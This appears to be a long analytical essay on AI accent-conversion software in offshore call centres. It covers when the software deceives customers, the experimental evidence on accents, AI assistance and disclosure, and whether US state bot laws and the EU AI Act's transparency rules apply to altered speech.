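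The company may also profit from the mistake. Outsource Accelerator, a website for the outsourcing industry, calls a mismatched accent a "red flag to weary customers" and puts the hourly cost of a worker at $25 in the United States and $12 in South-East Asia. Offshoring saves the company that $13 an hour whether or not customers know about it, but the company would lose some of the benefit if customers noticed and then complained or left.

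It is hard to tell how much of the profit comes from false beliefs. Krisp claims a 26% rise in sales conversion rates, but according to CXM's *Krisp Expands Accent Conversion to British English, Targeting UK-Facing Offshore Operations*, the company has not disclosed which deployments produced its figures. Some customers may have bought because they understood the offer better, and others because they thought they were talking to someone local. A company could test this by telling half of its customers about the software and the worker's location, then comparing sales. If the increase disappeared among the customers who were told, most of it probably came from the false belief or from prejudice rather than clarity.

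People understand each other partly by building up *common ground*, the things that each of them accepts and takes the other to accept. The linguists Babel and Cardoso also argue that when a company dupes customers about who they are talking to, it damages this cooperation and creates more opportunities for misunderstanding. Suppose a customer says her internet went down "right after the game last night". If the worker sounded Filipino, the customer might have added which game and when it ended. She doesn't explain this to a worker who sounds as if they are from Ohio, so the worker has to guess or ask an odd question.

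Babel and Cardoso don't measure how often this happens. Unfamiliar accents cause misunderstandings too, so the software could still make conversations clearer overall. But they do identify a drawback even for customers who don't mind offshoring.

### The same software on four calls

We can test these arguments by imagining four calls. In each, the worker is in Manila and the customer hears the same American accent, produced by the same program. The calls differ only in why the program is used and what people say about it.

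| Call | Does anyone intend a false belief? | Is a false belief foreseeable? | What if the customer asks where the worker is? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The customer turns on the software herself | No | No | True answer | No deception |
| The company uses it only for clarity | No | Yes | True answer | Misleading, perhaps negligently |
| The company uses it to hide offshoring | Yes | Yes | Evasive answer | Deception |
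| The worker says "I'm just down the road" | Yes | Yes | False answer | Lie |

Listeners can already run accent conversion themselves in online meetings, using software from Krisp. They get clearer speech and know that the accent is artificial. This makes it hard to object to accent conversion in itself. It also weakens the excuse that speech can't be made clearer without keeping the conversion secret, although a customer on an ordinary phone line would have to rely on the company to tell her.

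The noise-cancellation argument is strongest when the company uses the software only for clarity. The company wouldn't mind if every customer knew where the worker was, so it isn't deceiving anyone on the traditional definition. But it can foresee that many customers will be wrong about the worker's location, and a sentence at the start of the call would prevent this. If it never considers the problem, it is misleading them negligently in something like Saul's sense.

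On the call where the company is hiding its offshoring, the customer hears the same sound and every word is still true. But the defence that nobody made a false statement fails, because the company is using the accent to create a false belief, as Kant did with his packed luggage. The comparison with noise cancellation also fails, because the purpose is to hide the worker's location. The argument about discrimination keeps some force if the company is trying to protect its workers, but loses most of it if the company forbids them to name their country even when a polite customer has a good reason to ask.

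"I'm just down the road" is a lie with or without software, but the accent makes it much easier to believe. If the company put the sentence in a script, it is the author as well as the principal, and the worker only voices it. How much blame the worker shares depends partly on whether they could refuse. On Saul's view, this lie is hardly worse than using the accent to hide offshoring, because both are meant to produce the same false belief. Many people will still feel that the lie is worse, partly because the explicit assurance gives the customer even less reason to check. That reason holds even if lying has no special moral status.

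### Which features decide the matter?

The difference between using the software for clarity and using it to hide offshoring is intent, but outsiders can't observe intent directly, and companies often have mixed motives. Krisp's chief executive told UC Today that "the issue isn't speech, it's comprehension", but Krisp also advertises that its software makes workers sound local. A company's choices are better evidence of its intent than its slogans. Telling workers not to reveal where they are suggests an intent to deceive, as does refusing to use a version that is just as clear but sounds obviously artificial.

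Which accents a company changes may also indicate whether its aim is comprehension. If it is, the company should change whichever accents its customers struggle to understand. Telus, a Canadian telecommunications company, has a digital arm that uses accent software for offshore workers. Babel and Cardoso, writing about Telus, see no public indication that anyone applies the software to Québécois or Newfoundland accents. Maura Grossman, a research professor at the University of Waterloo, asked Global News whether companies would do this to an Australian or British accent, and a former call-centre worker quoted by Language Log wonders the same about Scottish and Irish accents. Comparing accents in this way is useful but not conclusive, since customers may have more trouble with an accent they rarely hear.

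When a company's intent is unclear, it matters more whether the company could foresee that customers would form a false belief. It can't use wanting clearer speech as an excuse if its vendor advertised that customers would think the workers were local. The company may not have deceived customers in the strict sense, but it knew what they were likely to believe and could easily have corrected it.

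The false belief also has to be about something that matters to the listener. A woman who wants to restart her router loses very little if she is wrong about where the support worker is. She loses more if she chose the company because it promised American support staff. Zhou Koval suggests asking how customers would react if they found out. This is a good rough test, but it also counts the anger of customers who simply dislike foreigners. It would be fairer to ask whether the customer has an unprejudiced reason for wanting to know. Consumer law has its own tests for whether a false belief matters.

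Finally, the customer may ask directly where the worker is. Carson (2001), in *Deception and Withholding Information in Sales*, argues that salespeople have a duty to answer customers' questions about what they are selling fully and honestly. If they can't or won't answer completely, they should make this clear and not pretend that they have. Applied to the worker's location, this would allow "I'm not able to tell you where I am", which makes clear that the question hasn't been answered. It would rule out "I'm right here with you", which is true in a sense but helps the customer go on believing something false. Many philosophers count that as deception too, because a straight answer would probably have corrected her belief.

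However, a truthful answer can help only customers who ask, and accent conversion makes them less likely to ask, as the Teleperformance employee on Sanas's website reported. So a company whose workers would all answer truthfully could still leave most of its customers with a false belief, and it shouldn't assume that customers who don't ask don't care.

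## What do experiments show about listeners, trust and disclosure?

There seem to be no published experiments on how customers react when they find out that software changed a worker's accent, and no published field trials comparing calls with and without the software. Related experiments have tested whether people believe accented speakers less, whether they notice when someone else supplies a speaker's words, and whether they lose trust in people who admit to using AI. These experiments give some idea of what customers would notice and mind, but each differs from an accent-converted phone call in important ways.

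### Do people believe accented speakers less?

If customers doubt a worker's advice because of an accent, removing the accent might help both the customers and the worker. The best-known evidence that accents cause such doubt comes from *Why don't we believe non-native speakers?* (2010), by Lev-Ari and Keysar. They played 45 trivia statements, such as "Ants don't sleep", to 30 native speakers of American English, and later excluded two who had guessed the purpose of the experiment. Each participant heard a third of the statements from native speakers, a third from people with mild foreign accents and a third from people with heavy ones, and marked each statement on a 14-centimetre line from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

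The average mark was 7.59 cm for native speakers, 6.95 cm for speakers with mild accents and 6.84 cm for those with heavy accents, so the gap between native and accented speakers was about 5% of the line. To rule out prejudice, the researchers told participants that the speakers were only reading out what the experimenter had written, and had each participant record a few statements too. They concluded that listeners mistake the effort of understanding an accent for a sign that the statement is false.

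In a second experiment, the researchers told 27 new listeners that the study was about whether people believe speakers less when they are hard to understand. These listeners believed mildly accented speakers about as much as native ones (7.52 and 7.47), but still believed heavily accented speakers less (6.9). This suggests that a one-sentence warning could provide some of the software's benefit without changing anyone's voice. But this time the listeners also heard each speaker's statements together, which may have helped them get used to the voice.

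Other researchers have struggled to repeat the original result. In *Foreign accent does not influence cognitive judgments* (2013), Souza and Markman report that 65 American students believed Brazilian and Korean speakers of English as much as they believed a native speaker. They then had 60 students listen to product reviews and estimate prices. Positive reviews led to higher estimates, but the reviewer's accent made no difference, even though other listeners had rated the accented reviews as much harder to understand. Background noise also made statements harder to understand without making them less believable. This counts against Lev-Ari and Keysar's explanation, because if the effort of understanding an accent reduces belief, noise should reduce it too.

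Both teams used only a few speakers, so either result could depend on particular voices. *Does Foreign-Accented Speech Affect Credibility?* (Lorenzoni, Faccio and Navarrete, 2024) used recordings of 40 speakers, half native Italians and half from 16 other countries. Sixty Italian listeners each heard only native or only foreign speakers, and rated how true statements were from 1 to 6. Statements they had not heard before averaged 3.58 in a native accent and 3.50 in a foreign one, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment was probably too small to rule out a gap as large as Lev-Ari and Keysar's, which would be about 0.25 on this scale. Hearing a statement a second time raised its rating by about 0.6, whatever the accent.

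Lorenzoni and colleagues also review the other attempts. A later experiment by Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari found that listeners believed Polish-accented English less, but the gap was smaller if they had already heard the accent for a while. A Swiss experiment found no gap. Other research in the review found that listeners can adjust to a foreign accent within a minute or two. If accents reduce belief, the effect may therefore wear off early in a five-minute call.

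There is stronger evidence that an accent changes what people think of the speaker. Lorenzoni and colleagues asked 109 other Italians to rate the 40 voices, and the foreign speakers scored lower on 8 of 11 traits. For honesty, they averaged 4.14 out of 7, compared with 4.72 for the native speakers. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026) summarises research in which people judged speakers with standard accents to be warmer and more competent in job interviews. The bias is stronger against women and against groups that already face stigma.

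But the speakers' lower scores did not predict whether listeners believed them. Accent conversion may therefore improve customers' opinions of a worker more than it increases their belief in what the worker says. This is a guess, because all of these experiments used natural accents.

### Do listeners notice when someone else supplies the words?

In the late 1970s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram trained people to repeat words a fraction of a second after hearing them through a hidden earpiece. He called the combination of one person's body and another's words a *cyranoid*, after Cyrano de Bergerac, who gives a handsome but inarticulate man the words to woo a woman. Milgram supplied the words for 11- and 12-year-old children while teachers interviewed them, and the teachers did not notice. He never published a journal article about this work.

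*The Body That Speaks* (Gillespie and Corti, 2016) describes the first systematic experiments with cyranoids, people who speak another person's words in conversation. In one, 40 participants each talked for ten minutes with someone who either spoke normally or repeated another adult's words, and those who met the cyranoid did not notice. In the other, 72 people in small groups spent 20 minutes interviewing a 12-year-old boy or a 37-year-old professor. Some of them met the boy speaking the professor's words, or the professor speaking the boy's, and still believed that the person in front of them was speaking for himself.

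The same researchers also replaced the hidden human with a chatbot and called the result an *echoborg*. *A truly human interface* (2015), by Corti and Gillespie, reports three experiments comparing an echoborg with a chatbot whose replies appeared as text on a screen.

| What participants knew | What the researchers counted | Text | Echoborg |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of two partners was a chatbot | Correctly picked the human | 21 of 21 | 18 of 20 |
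| The partner was using a chatbot's words or imitating a chatbot | Thought the partner was imitating one | 11 of 30 | 22 of 28 |
| Nothing about chatbots | Felt they had talked to a machine | 14 of 21 | 3 of 20 |

The last row is closest to a customer's situation, since customers have no reason to expect software. Of the 20 people who met the echoborg, only 3 thought of a machine, but 15 suspected that she was acting or using a script. The chatbots were poor by today's standards and took about four to six seconds on average to reply, so a current model would presumably arouse less suspicion.

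If rewriting software makes a worker say something odd or insincere, the customer is therefore likely to think the worker is odd or insincere. Customers who notice something odd about converted speech but don't mention it, as some who hear Krisp's converted speech may, could also be attributing it to the worker.

These experiments apply more to rewriting than to accent conversion, because they changed who chose the words and left the speaker's voice unchanged. Unlike a customer on the phone, who has only the voice to judge by, the participants could also see a human body in front of them, which must have made it harder to suspect a machine.

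### What happens when AI suggests the wording?

Customer-service experiments with AI suggestions are much larger. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied 5,172 workers who answered questions by text chat for an American software company. Most of the workers were in the Philippines, and the customers were small-business owners in the United States. An AI system suggested replies that only the worker could see, and the worker could send, edit or ignore them. The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare workers who had it with those who did not.

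Workers with the system resolved 15% more issues per hour. The researchers also used a language model to score how likely it was that a native speaker of American English had written each worker's messages. The scores were already high, but they rose further with the system, and rose more for workers in the Philippines than for those in the United States. Wishing the customer "a blessed day", which is common among Filipino workers but unusual in America, could lower a worker's score.

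Customers became more polite and asked to speak to a manager less often. This is probably the closest we have to a field study of accent conversion, since the software made workers seem more American and customers then treated them better. But the software's suggestions also helped workers answer faster and more sympathetically, and the researchers did not measure where customers thought the workers were. We can't tell how much of the politeness came from better service and how much from customers' mistaken beliefs about the workers.

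An experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, suggests that better service could explain much of why customers rate AI-assisted workers more highly. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, analysed a four-week trial in which the company randomly gave about half of 5,940 new workers an AI system that suggested diagnoses and solutions. Again, only the workers could see the suggestions. Access to the system raised average customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, and the researchers estimate that using it in a chat raised the rating by about 0.18. Workers and customers presumably shared a language, so the AI probably raised ratings without hiding that anyone was foreign.

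Alibaba's customers were happier when workers had access to the AI, but they were no less likely to come back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. This suggests that the AI didn't help solve more of their problems. Customers also wrote shorter messages, sent fewer pictures and gave more brief replies of agreement. The workers whom customers had previously rated highest got lower ratings when they had access to the AI, and more of their customers came back.

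Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas ran a year-long experiment with 138 workers and more than 250,000 chats. According to Harvard Business School's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, it showed both when AI improves service and when it backfires. In Ni and colleagues' summary, AI suggestions improved customers' mood on average, but the effect depended on what customers wanted and on their earlier experience with a chatbot.

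Unlike these studies, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) measured what happens when the other person suspects AI. In the experiment, 219 pairs of strangers discussed a policy issue by text, and some of them, chosen at random, could click to send "smart replies", which are short messages suggested by AI. About 14% of messages were smart replies. Afterwards, each person rated their partner and guessed how often the partner had used AI.

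When people used more smart replies, their partners rated them as more cooperative and felt closer to them, but when people suspected their partner of using more, they rated the partner as less cooperative and felt less close. They were also bad at judging how much their partner used smart replies. The correlation between suspected and actual use was 0.22, so actual use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in suspicion.

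The finding that using smart replies has a benefit is based on random assignment, so it is fairly good evidence of cause and effect. The link between suspicion and harm is only a correlation, and participants who already disliked their partner may have been readier to accuse them of using AI. If suspicion does cause the harm, it also harms people who are suspected but wrote every word themselves. Something similar could happen in call centres if accent software became well known. Customers might think a worker in Manila who grew up in California had a fake accent when it was real.

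A second experiment, with 291 pairs, tested whether suggestions affect the tone of a conversation. Pairs who received negative suggestions had more negative conversations than those who received positive ones, but the difference nearly vanished when the researchers excluded the suggested messages from the analysis. Whoever chooses the suggestions can therefore change how people address each other, even if those people are free to ignore the suggestions.

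### Does admitting to AI use lower trust?

Hohenstein and colleagues' results suggest that a company does best if its workers use AI and nobody suspects it. Experiments on disclosure are consistent with this. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, of the University of Arizona, ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. People consistently trusted someone less after that person admitted to using AI, according to the university's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The abstract of their paper, *The transparency dilemma*, lists communication, analytics and art among the tasks covered.

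Being found out seems to be worse. In their own account for the University of Arizona, the researchers say that people who stay silent risk exposure, which their findings suggest "erodes trust even more". This looks like an argument for honesty, but it depends on how likely exposure is. Suppose that disclosing the software costs a company an amount of trust *d*, that being found out costs a larger amount *e*, and that the probability of being found out is *p*. If the company cares only about trust, it will prefer silence whenever

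p × e < d

If customers who discover undisclosed AI lose ten times as much trust as customers who are told about it, a company still loses less trust overall by not telling them, as long as fewer than one in ten finds out. The experiments with cyranoids and smart replies suggest that few customers would find out by listening.

But customers can also learn about the software from the news, and then many find out at once. A company that estimates *p* from how many customers complain during calls will therefore underestimate its risk. Teleperformance's customers, for example, may not have known that it used accent conversion until newspapers reported it in 2025.

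The loss of trust also doesn't justify not telling people. Unless it comes entirely from prejudice, it is some evidence that customers consider the software relevant.

It is unclear whether disclosing accent conversion would reduce trust as much. Schilke and Reimann studied people who had used AI in their work, and someone who learns that AI helped to write a report may reasonably wonder how much effort or judgement its author put in. An accent converter doesn't diagnose the customer's problem or decide whether to give her a refund, so disclosing it might reduce trust less. But telling a customer about the software also reveals that the worker has an accent the company thought worth changing, and she may guess that the call centre is abroad. She could be reacting to the AI, to the offshoring or to the company having hidden it. An experiment would have to tell customers about these separately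 to find out which one they minded.

Some newer evidence is less discouraging. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested how much detail news organisations should give readers about their use of AI. It found that not every disclosure produces the dilemma that Schilke and Reimann describe, although readers' wish for more transparency can still conflict with their trust in the article. How much trust a company loses by disclosing AI use may therefore depend partly on how it words the disclosure. The loss may also change over time. Schilke and Reimann say it is unclear whether it will last as AI becomes more common, and many more people use AI at work now than when they ran their experiments.

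### What do vendors' figures compare?

Academic researchers have tested accent conversion on listeners, but mostly to find out how the speech sounds. Kim and colleagues, for example, had each listener rate 20 short samples. Their own converter came closest to the target accent, but an automatic transcriber made more mistakes with its output. Tests like this don't measure whether a customer understands her bill better, trusts the worker more or would object if she knew the accent had been converted.

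Vendors publish results from real calls but rarely explain what they compared. Vonage quotes a customer, Champion Power Equipment, that reports a 25% increase in problems solved on the first call and 20% fewer abandoned calls. The quotation appears on a page that also advertises accent conversion, but Champion credits noise cancellation. Champion mentions no comparison group, and its 25% increase could mean a rise from 60% to 75% of calls or from 60% to 85%. It is also odd to credit noise cancellation for the drop in abandoned calls, because callers usually hang up while waiting to reach a worker. The software could help only indirectly, for instance by shortening other calls and so reducing the queue.

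Simply comparing results before and after a company installs the software can be misleading. Omind's *AI Accent Conversion for Call Centers Improving Live Customer Conversations*, which is unusually frank for a vendor's page, warns that shorter calls may come from the season, a new script or a change in staffing. It advises companies not to quote a percentage improvement until they have evidence that the software caused it. Companies may also buy the software after a few especially bad months, in which case their results would probably have improved anyway.

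Krisp claims a rise in sales conversion but hasn't disclosed the source of the figure, so nobody outside the company can check it for these problems. There may still be a real effect. AI tools can have large effects in customer service, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues used a careful comparison and found a 15% rise in productivity. But they studied written suggestions, which help workers solve problems as well as express themselves.

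A proper trial of accent conversion would be fairly cheap. If workers solve 70% of problems on the first call, a company would need about 8,000 calls with the software and 8,000 without to detect a rise to 72% by the usual statistical standards. A thousand workers taking 20 calls each would handle that many in a day. The trial would have to run longer because calls with the same worker tend to have similar results, but a few weeks would probably be enough. The company could also ask customers afterwards where they thought the worker was, then tell some of them about the software and record how they reacted. Vendors and call centres may well have run such trials without publishing the results.

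### How far does evidence about voice bots apply?

Some research on voice bots is useful here because it also concerns customers who hear synthetic speech. *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls* (2026) reports two experiments, with 455 and 199 American listeners, who heard pairs of synthetic or human voices speak the same line in a customer-service call. Half of the listeners chose the voice that sounded more like a real person, and the other half chose the one they would prefer to talk to. The two groups' choices differed. If the same is true of accent conversion, customers may not like the most convincing American accent best, and a company might lose little by choosing a version that sounds slightly artificial. But these listeners were judging clips of other people's calls and had no problem of their own to solve.

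Experiments on disclosure are harder to apply to accent conversion. A customer who learns that she is talking to a voice bot learns that no human is on the line to sympathise with her or make an exception, whereas one who learns about accent conversion still has a human to talk to. If people distrust bots because they doubt that a machine can understand them, that distrust shouldn't extend to a worker whose accent has been changed. But disclosing accent conversion may also reveal that the company has been hiding where the worker is, and few people would have that complaint about a bot.

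Gillespie and Corti report that people did more to clear up misunderstandings when they believed they were talking to a human who was speaking for themselves, even though a chatbot was choosing the words. A customer who learns that she is talking to a bot may therefore make less effort to be understood. Telling her about accent conversion needn't have this effect, because she would still believe she is talking to a human. Rewriting is harder to judge, because as software chooses more of the worker's words, the customer's position becomes more like that of someone talking to a bot, and the evidence about bots becomes a better guide to how she would react.

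## Do bot disclosure laws cover a human whose speech is altered?

Bot disclosure laws mostly don't cover a human whose speech is altered, because they make a business tell people when they are dealing with a machine, and the worker in Manila is a human. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) describes a growing number of American state laws that require companies to disclose that customers "are not communicating with humans". A company that played that notice before a call with accent conversion would be telling its customers something false.

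Bot disclosure laws depend on whether a human is there, not on how software has changed the human's message. The EU's AI Act comes closer to covering altered speech, because two of its duties concern artificial content and can apply even when a human is speaking. However, one results in a mark that callers can't hear, and it is unsettled whether the other applies to accent conversion.

### California's bot law

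California's bot law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrow. A company breaks it only if it uses a bot and meets all of the law's other conditions. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17940* defines a bot as an "automated online account" for which "all or substantially all" of the actions or posts are "not the result of a person". A worker whose speech passes through noise removal, accent conversion or voice conversion still runs the conversation, so nothing on the call counts as a bot.

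Rewriting is harder to place, because the worker doesn't choose all of the words. An article from ABTL (2019), an association of business trial lawyers, points out that the law doesn't define "substantially all" or "the result of a person". It suggests that a customer-service account that asks a few automated questions before an employee takes over might not be a bot, even though much of it is automated. Software that changes "I'll try to refund you" to "I will refund you" automates far less than that. The hard case would be a worker who reads out everything an AI supplies, like the woman in Corti and Gillespie's echoborg experiments, because the definition doesn't make clear whether speaking the words or choosing them is what counts.

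The law also covers only communication "online", which means on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. An ordinary phone call doesn't fit that description, so the law may not cover even a voice bot if it uses a phone line. It might cover a call placed inside a bank's app.

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941* also requires intent. It prohibits using a bot with the intent to mislead someone about its "artificial identity", but only if the user also aims at "knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication" in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), legislators in 2018 worried mainly about bots that deceptively influenced commerce and politics.

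A company that uses accent conversion to hide its offshoring probably commits neither deception. It misleads customers about where the worker is, but the worker has no artificial identity, and everything they say about the product may be true. A worker who says "I'm just down the road" to close a sale deceives the customer about the content of the conversation, but the law doesn't apply because the worker isn't a bot.

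The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025) would have extended the definition of "bot" to accounts and applications whose actions or posts are substantially all "outputs of generative artificial intelligence", which arguably describes everything a customer hears through an accent converter. But the bill's duties applied to people who use a bot to "autonomously communicate", and the bot had to disclose that it was "a bot and not a human being", which a human worker could not truthfully say. The bill stalled in committee in August 2025, and the old definition still stands. Section 17942 of California's existing law says that its duties are in addition to those in other laws, so a company that falls outside the bot law may still break a different one.

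### California's new customer-service law

In September 2026 California enacted AB 1609. According to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not represent a customer-service chatbot as human, and must disclose the chatbot if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. Unlike the older law, AB 1609 applies to phone lines and doesn't require a prosecutor to prove intent to deceive.

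The law still doesn't cover altered speech. It defines a customer-service chatbot as an AI system with a "natural language interface" that gives "adaptive, human-like responses to user inputs". An accent or voice converter doesn't respond to the customer, because the worker answers her questions. A rewriter does produce new words, but it bases them on what the worker said rather than what the customer asked, so it probably isn't a chatbot either.

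AB 1609 also requires these businesses to help customers reach a person, and to make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or arrange an appointment. The law defines a customer service agent as a "natural person" who works for the business as an employee, contractor or representative. A worker in Manila who speaks through accent conversion meets that definition, which doesn't mention voice or location. An offshore call centre is probably one of the cheaper ways to comply, so the law could even increase demand for accent software, an odd result for a bill sponsored by a district of the Communications Workers of America. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) says of AI chatbots that "everybody hates them" and treats access to a human as the solution, but doesn't consider that software might alter that human's speech.

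The law treats calls that mix AI and human speakers oddly. Suppose a human supervisor, speaking with a converted accent, takes over a customer's AI-led call halfway through. The company must disclose the AI in the first half if the customer might mistake it for a person. In the second half, the company doesn't have to tell her that the supervisor's voice is altered, because she is talking to a human. Only public prosecutors can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one.

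### Maine, Utah and the companion laws

Maine's law covers the widest range of technology. The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot to engage in trade* (2025) applies to a chatbot "or any other computer technology" that a business uses in trade with consumers. That phrase includes accent converters and even noise cancellation. The law also doesn't require intent to deceive. It applies if the technology "may mislead or deceive a reasonable consumer".

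Maine's law applies only when a consumer is misled "into believing that the consumer is engaging with a human being". Without that phrase, it would probably cover undisclosed accent conversion. But a customer who hears a worker in Manila through voice conversion is right that she is engaging with a human, even if she is wrong about where the worker is and what the worker sounds like. Only extreme rewriting might be covered. If a worker merely repeats what an AI supplies, a customer could argue that she was never really engaging with a human, although a court might well answer that she was talking to one.

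Utah's disclosure rule depends more on what is at stake. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that the state requires a "prominent" disclosure in higher-risk interactions related to regulated occupations, such as financial, health or legal services, even if the consumer doesn't ask. If a nurse gives advice by phone through an accent converter, the patient has good reason to want to know that the software might have turned "fifteen" into "fifty". But the law probably doesn't help the patient, who isn't interacting with a chatbot, because National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) groups Utah's statute with the chatbot laws of California, Maine and New Jersey.

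Eleven states had passed chatbot laws by June 2026, according to Eichen and Leong's *Chatbot laws* (2026). Several of these laws concern not commerce but AI companions, which people talk to for friendship or emotional support. New York's companion law has applied since November 2025 and requires regular reminders that the user is talking to AI, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Washington's law starts in January 2027 and excludes systems that companies use only for customer service, according to the National Law Review. California's companion law has a similar exclusion, according to the law firm O'Melveny. These companion laws therefore wouldn't cover a call centre that put a voice bot on every line, let alone one that used an accent converter.

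California's AI Transparency Act concerns artificial content rather than the absence of a human. Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains that the Act requires "latent" and "manifest" disclosures in AI-generated content, with a compliance date of 2 August 2026. A latent disclosure is hidden in the content, while a manifest one is meant to be noticed. It is less clear how these disclosures would work on a live call, where the customer has no file to inspect.

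### Is the customer interacting with an AI system?

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) gives the Commission's interpretation, which is not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The rules can apply to companies outside Europe. If a call centre in Manila uses accent software on calls to customers in Dublin, both the call centre and the software's vendor may have duties under Article 50.

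The EU's equivalent of a bot disclosure law requires vendors to design AI systems so that people know when they are interacting with one. The European Commission interprets this as covering only direct interaction. Its guidelines exclude "indirect or mediated human interaction", such as when "customer service representatives use AI assistance tools to help them communicate". The Commission's page of answers to common questions, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, adds that for the rule to apply, the AI must communicate with the person directly and not "through a human intermediary".

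The example seems to fit accent conversion and voice conversion, because the worker is the intermediary. A second reason to exclude them is that an accent converter on the worker's side receives nothing from the customer. The European Commission says an AI system interacts with someone only if it can take in what they say or do and respond to it. The Commission's guidelines also list automated translation tools among systems that don't interact directly with people.

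The law is less clear about rewriting within one language. When a service blends AI responses with human ones, the European Commission requires disclosure of the AI-generated parts unless they have been "properly reviewed and sent by humans". Agent-assist software meets this condition if the worker reads a suggestion and decides whether to use it, but a silent rewriter doesn't, because the customer hears the new words before the worker can review them. A regulator could use this passage against silent rewriting, but would also have to argue that a customer can interact directly with software that processes only the worker's speech, and that argument seems hard to win.

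### Marks that only software can read

Vendors must also mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it as artificial, and make a detection tool available. This duty applies whether or not a human is present. In the guidelines, the European Commission applies it to newly generated recordings, existing recordings that AI alters, and mixtures of human and artificial material.

The Act exempts "standard editing" and systems that don't substantially alter the material or its meaning. The Commission gives noise reduction as one example of an exempt change. Paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning needs a mark, as does the "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice".

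Accent conversion probably needs marking, though the Commission's guidelines never mention it. An accent converter produces realistic speech in the worker's voice, which on a literal reading requires a mark. A vendor could argue that it only makes the speaker clearer, like noise reduction, and leaves the meaning alone. But the Commission counts an alteration as substantial if it significantly changes either the material or its meaning, and accent conversion regenerates the entire sound. The Commission also treats changes to "meaning, style or intent" as a sign that editing is substantial, and an accent is plausibly part of a person's style. The case for marking voice conversion is stronger, since it also replaces the worker's own voice.

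Whether rewriting requires a mark depends partly on the output. Correcting grammar in a text needs no mark, but if the software then speaks the corrected sentence in a copy of the worker's voice, the synthesis presumably does. Live translation raises the same problem. The guidelines exempt "AI-generated translations of text" and don't address spoken translation, so a phone that speaks French in its owner's voice combines an exempt step with one that normally requires marking.

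The European Commission exempts assistive technology for people with disabilities if it only transforms what the person really said. This includes customised synthetic voices. A system like STEAMROLLER, which makes stuttered speech fluent, could qualify if it kept the meaning. Vendors of accent-changing software would have trouble using this exemption because a Filipino accent isn't a disability, even though they also describe their products as helping people to be understood.

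Vendors that had put a system on the market before 2 August 2026, including accent converters, had until 2 December 2026 to add marks. Vendors can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, which the Commission and the AI Board have assessed as adequate. Those that don't sign it have to show compliance in some other way.

A customer on the phone cannot notice a mark herself, because it may be metadata attached to a file she never receives or a pattern in the sound that only software can recognise. To learn anything from it, she would have to suspect the voice, record the call and run the recording through the right detection tool. The European Commission interprets "first exposure" for this duty as the moment when someone who wants to verify the content opens the tool. A mark could still help a regulator or journalist who has a recording, if the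 mark survived compression on the phone line.

The guidelines let vendors leave live content unmarked if nobody records it, marking isn't technically feasible, and the listeners know that it is AI-generated. This exemption might have led to a spoken notice, since an alteration that listeners don't know about fails the last condition. But call centres often record their calls, which rules out the exemption even with a notice.

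### Is converted speech a deepfake?

If altered speech counts as a deepfake, Article 50 of the EU AI Act could require a notice that customers can hear. Deployers must label deepfakes, and the Act defines a deepfake as an image, video or audio that AI has made or altered, that resembles someone or something existing, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful".

The European Commission interprets "deepfake" broadly. The person in the content doesn't have to be real, as long as they could plausibly exist. It may be enough that the content would fool elderly people or others in the likely audience who are easier to mislead. The deployer doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. So if converted speech is a deepfake, a company has to label it whether it wants clearer speech or wants to hide its offshoring.

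The best evidence about accent conversion is a radio example from the European Commission, which says that adjusting a broadcast's volume or removing noise doesn't create a deepfake if it doesn't change "the actual words spoken by speakers or their way of speaking". An accent is surely part of a way of speaking. Converted speech also resembles an existing person, the worker, and customers take it for the worker's natural speech.

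A court could still reasonably decide either way, since failing to match an example of something harmless doesn't make a recording a deepfake. The Commission also allows for changes that hardly affect whether people find the content authentic, and mentions adapting audio parameters and improving accessibility. A vendor could argue that the customer hears the worker's own words in the worker's own voice, only more clearly. That argument is weaker if the vendor also advertises how local its users sound. The guidelines' examples of deepfakes are images, videos and a podcast, not live conversations, although the Commission treats live output as content when it discusses marking.

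Voice conversion is easier to classify. A customer who hears a company's brand voice believes she is hearing the natural voice of a person who could exist, which fits the Commission's interpretation well. The clearest case is undisclosed rewriting in the worker's own voice, because the customer hears a real person appear to say something they didn't say, much like the Commission's example of a podcast with cloned voices of its regular presenters. Live translation is different if the listener knows about it, because she isn't misled about who chose the words. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so someone who translates a call to a relative has no duty to label it.

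If altered speech is a deepfake, the deployer must disclose the alteration by the time the customer first hears the speech, in a form she can notice without special tools. On a phone call, that would normally mean a spoken notice at the start. The European Commission rules out relying on the machine-readable mark, and a sentence in the terms of use, which customers often don't read, would not be clear enough either.

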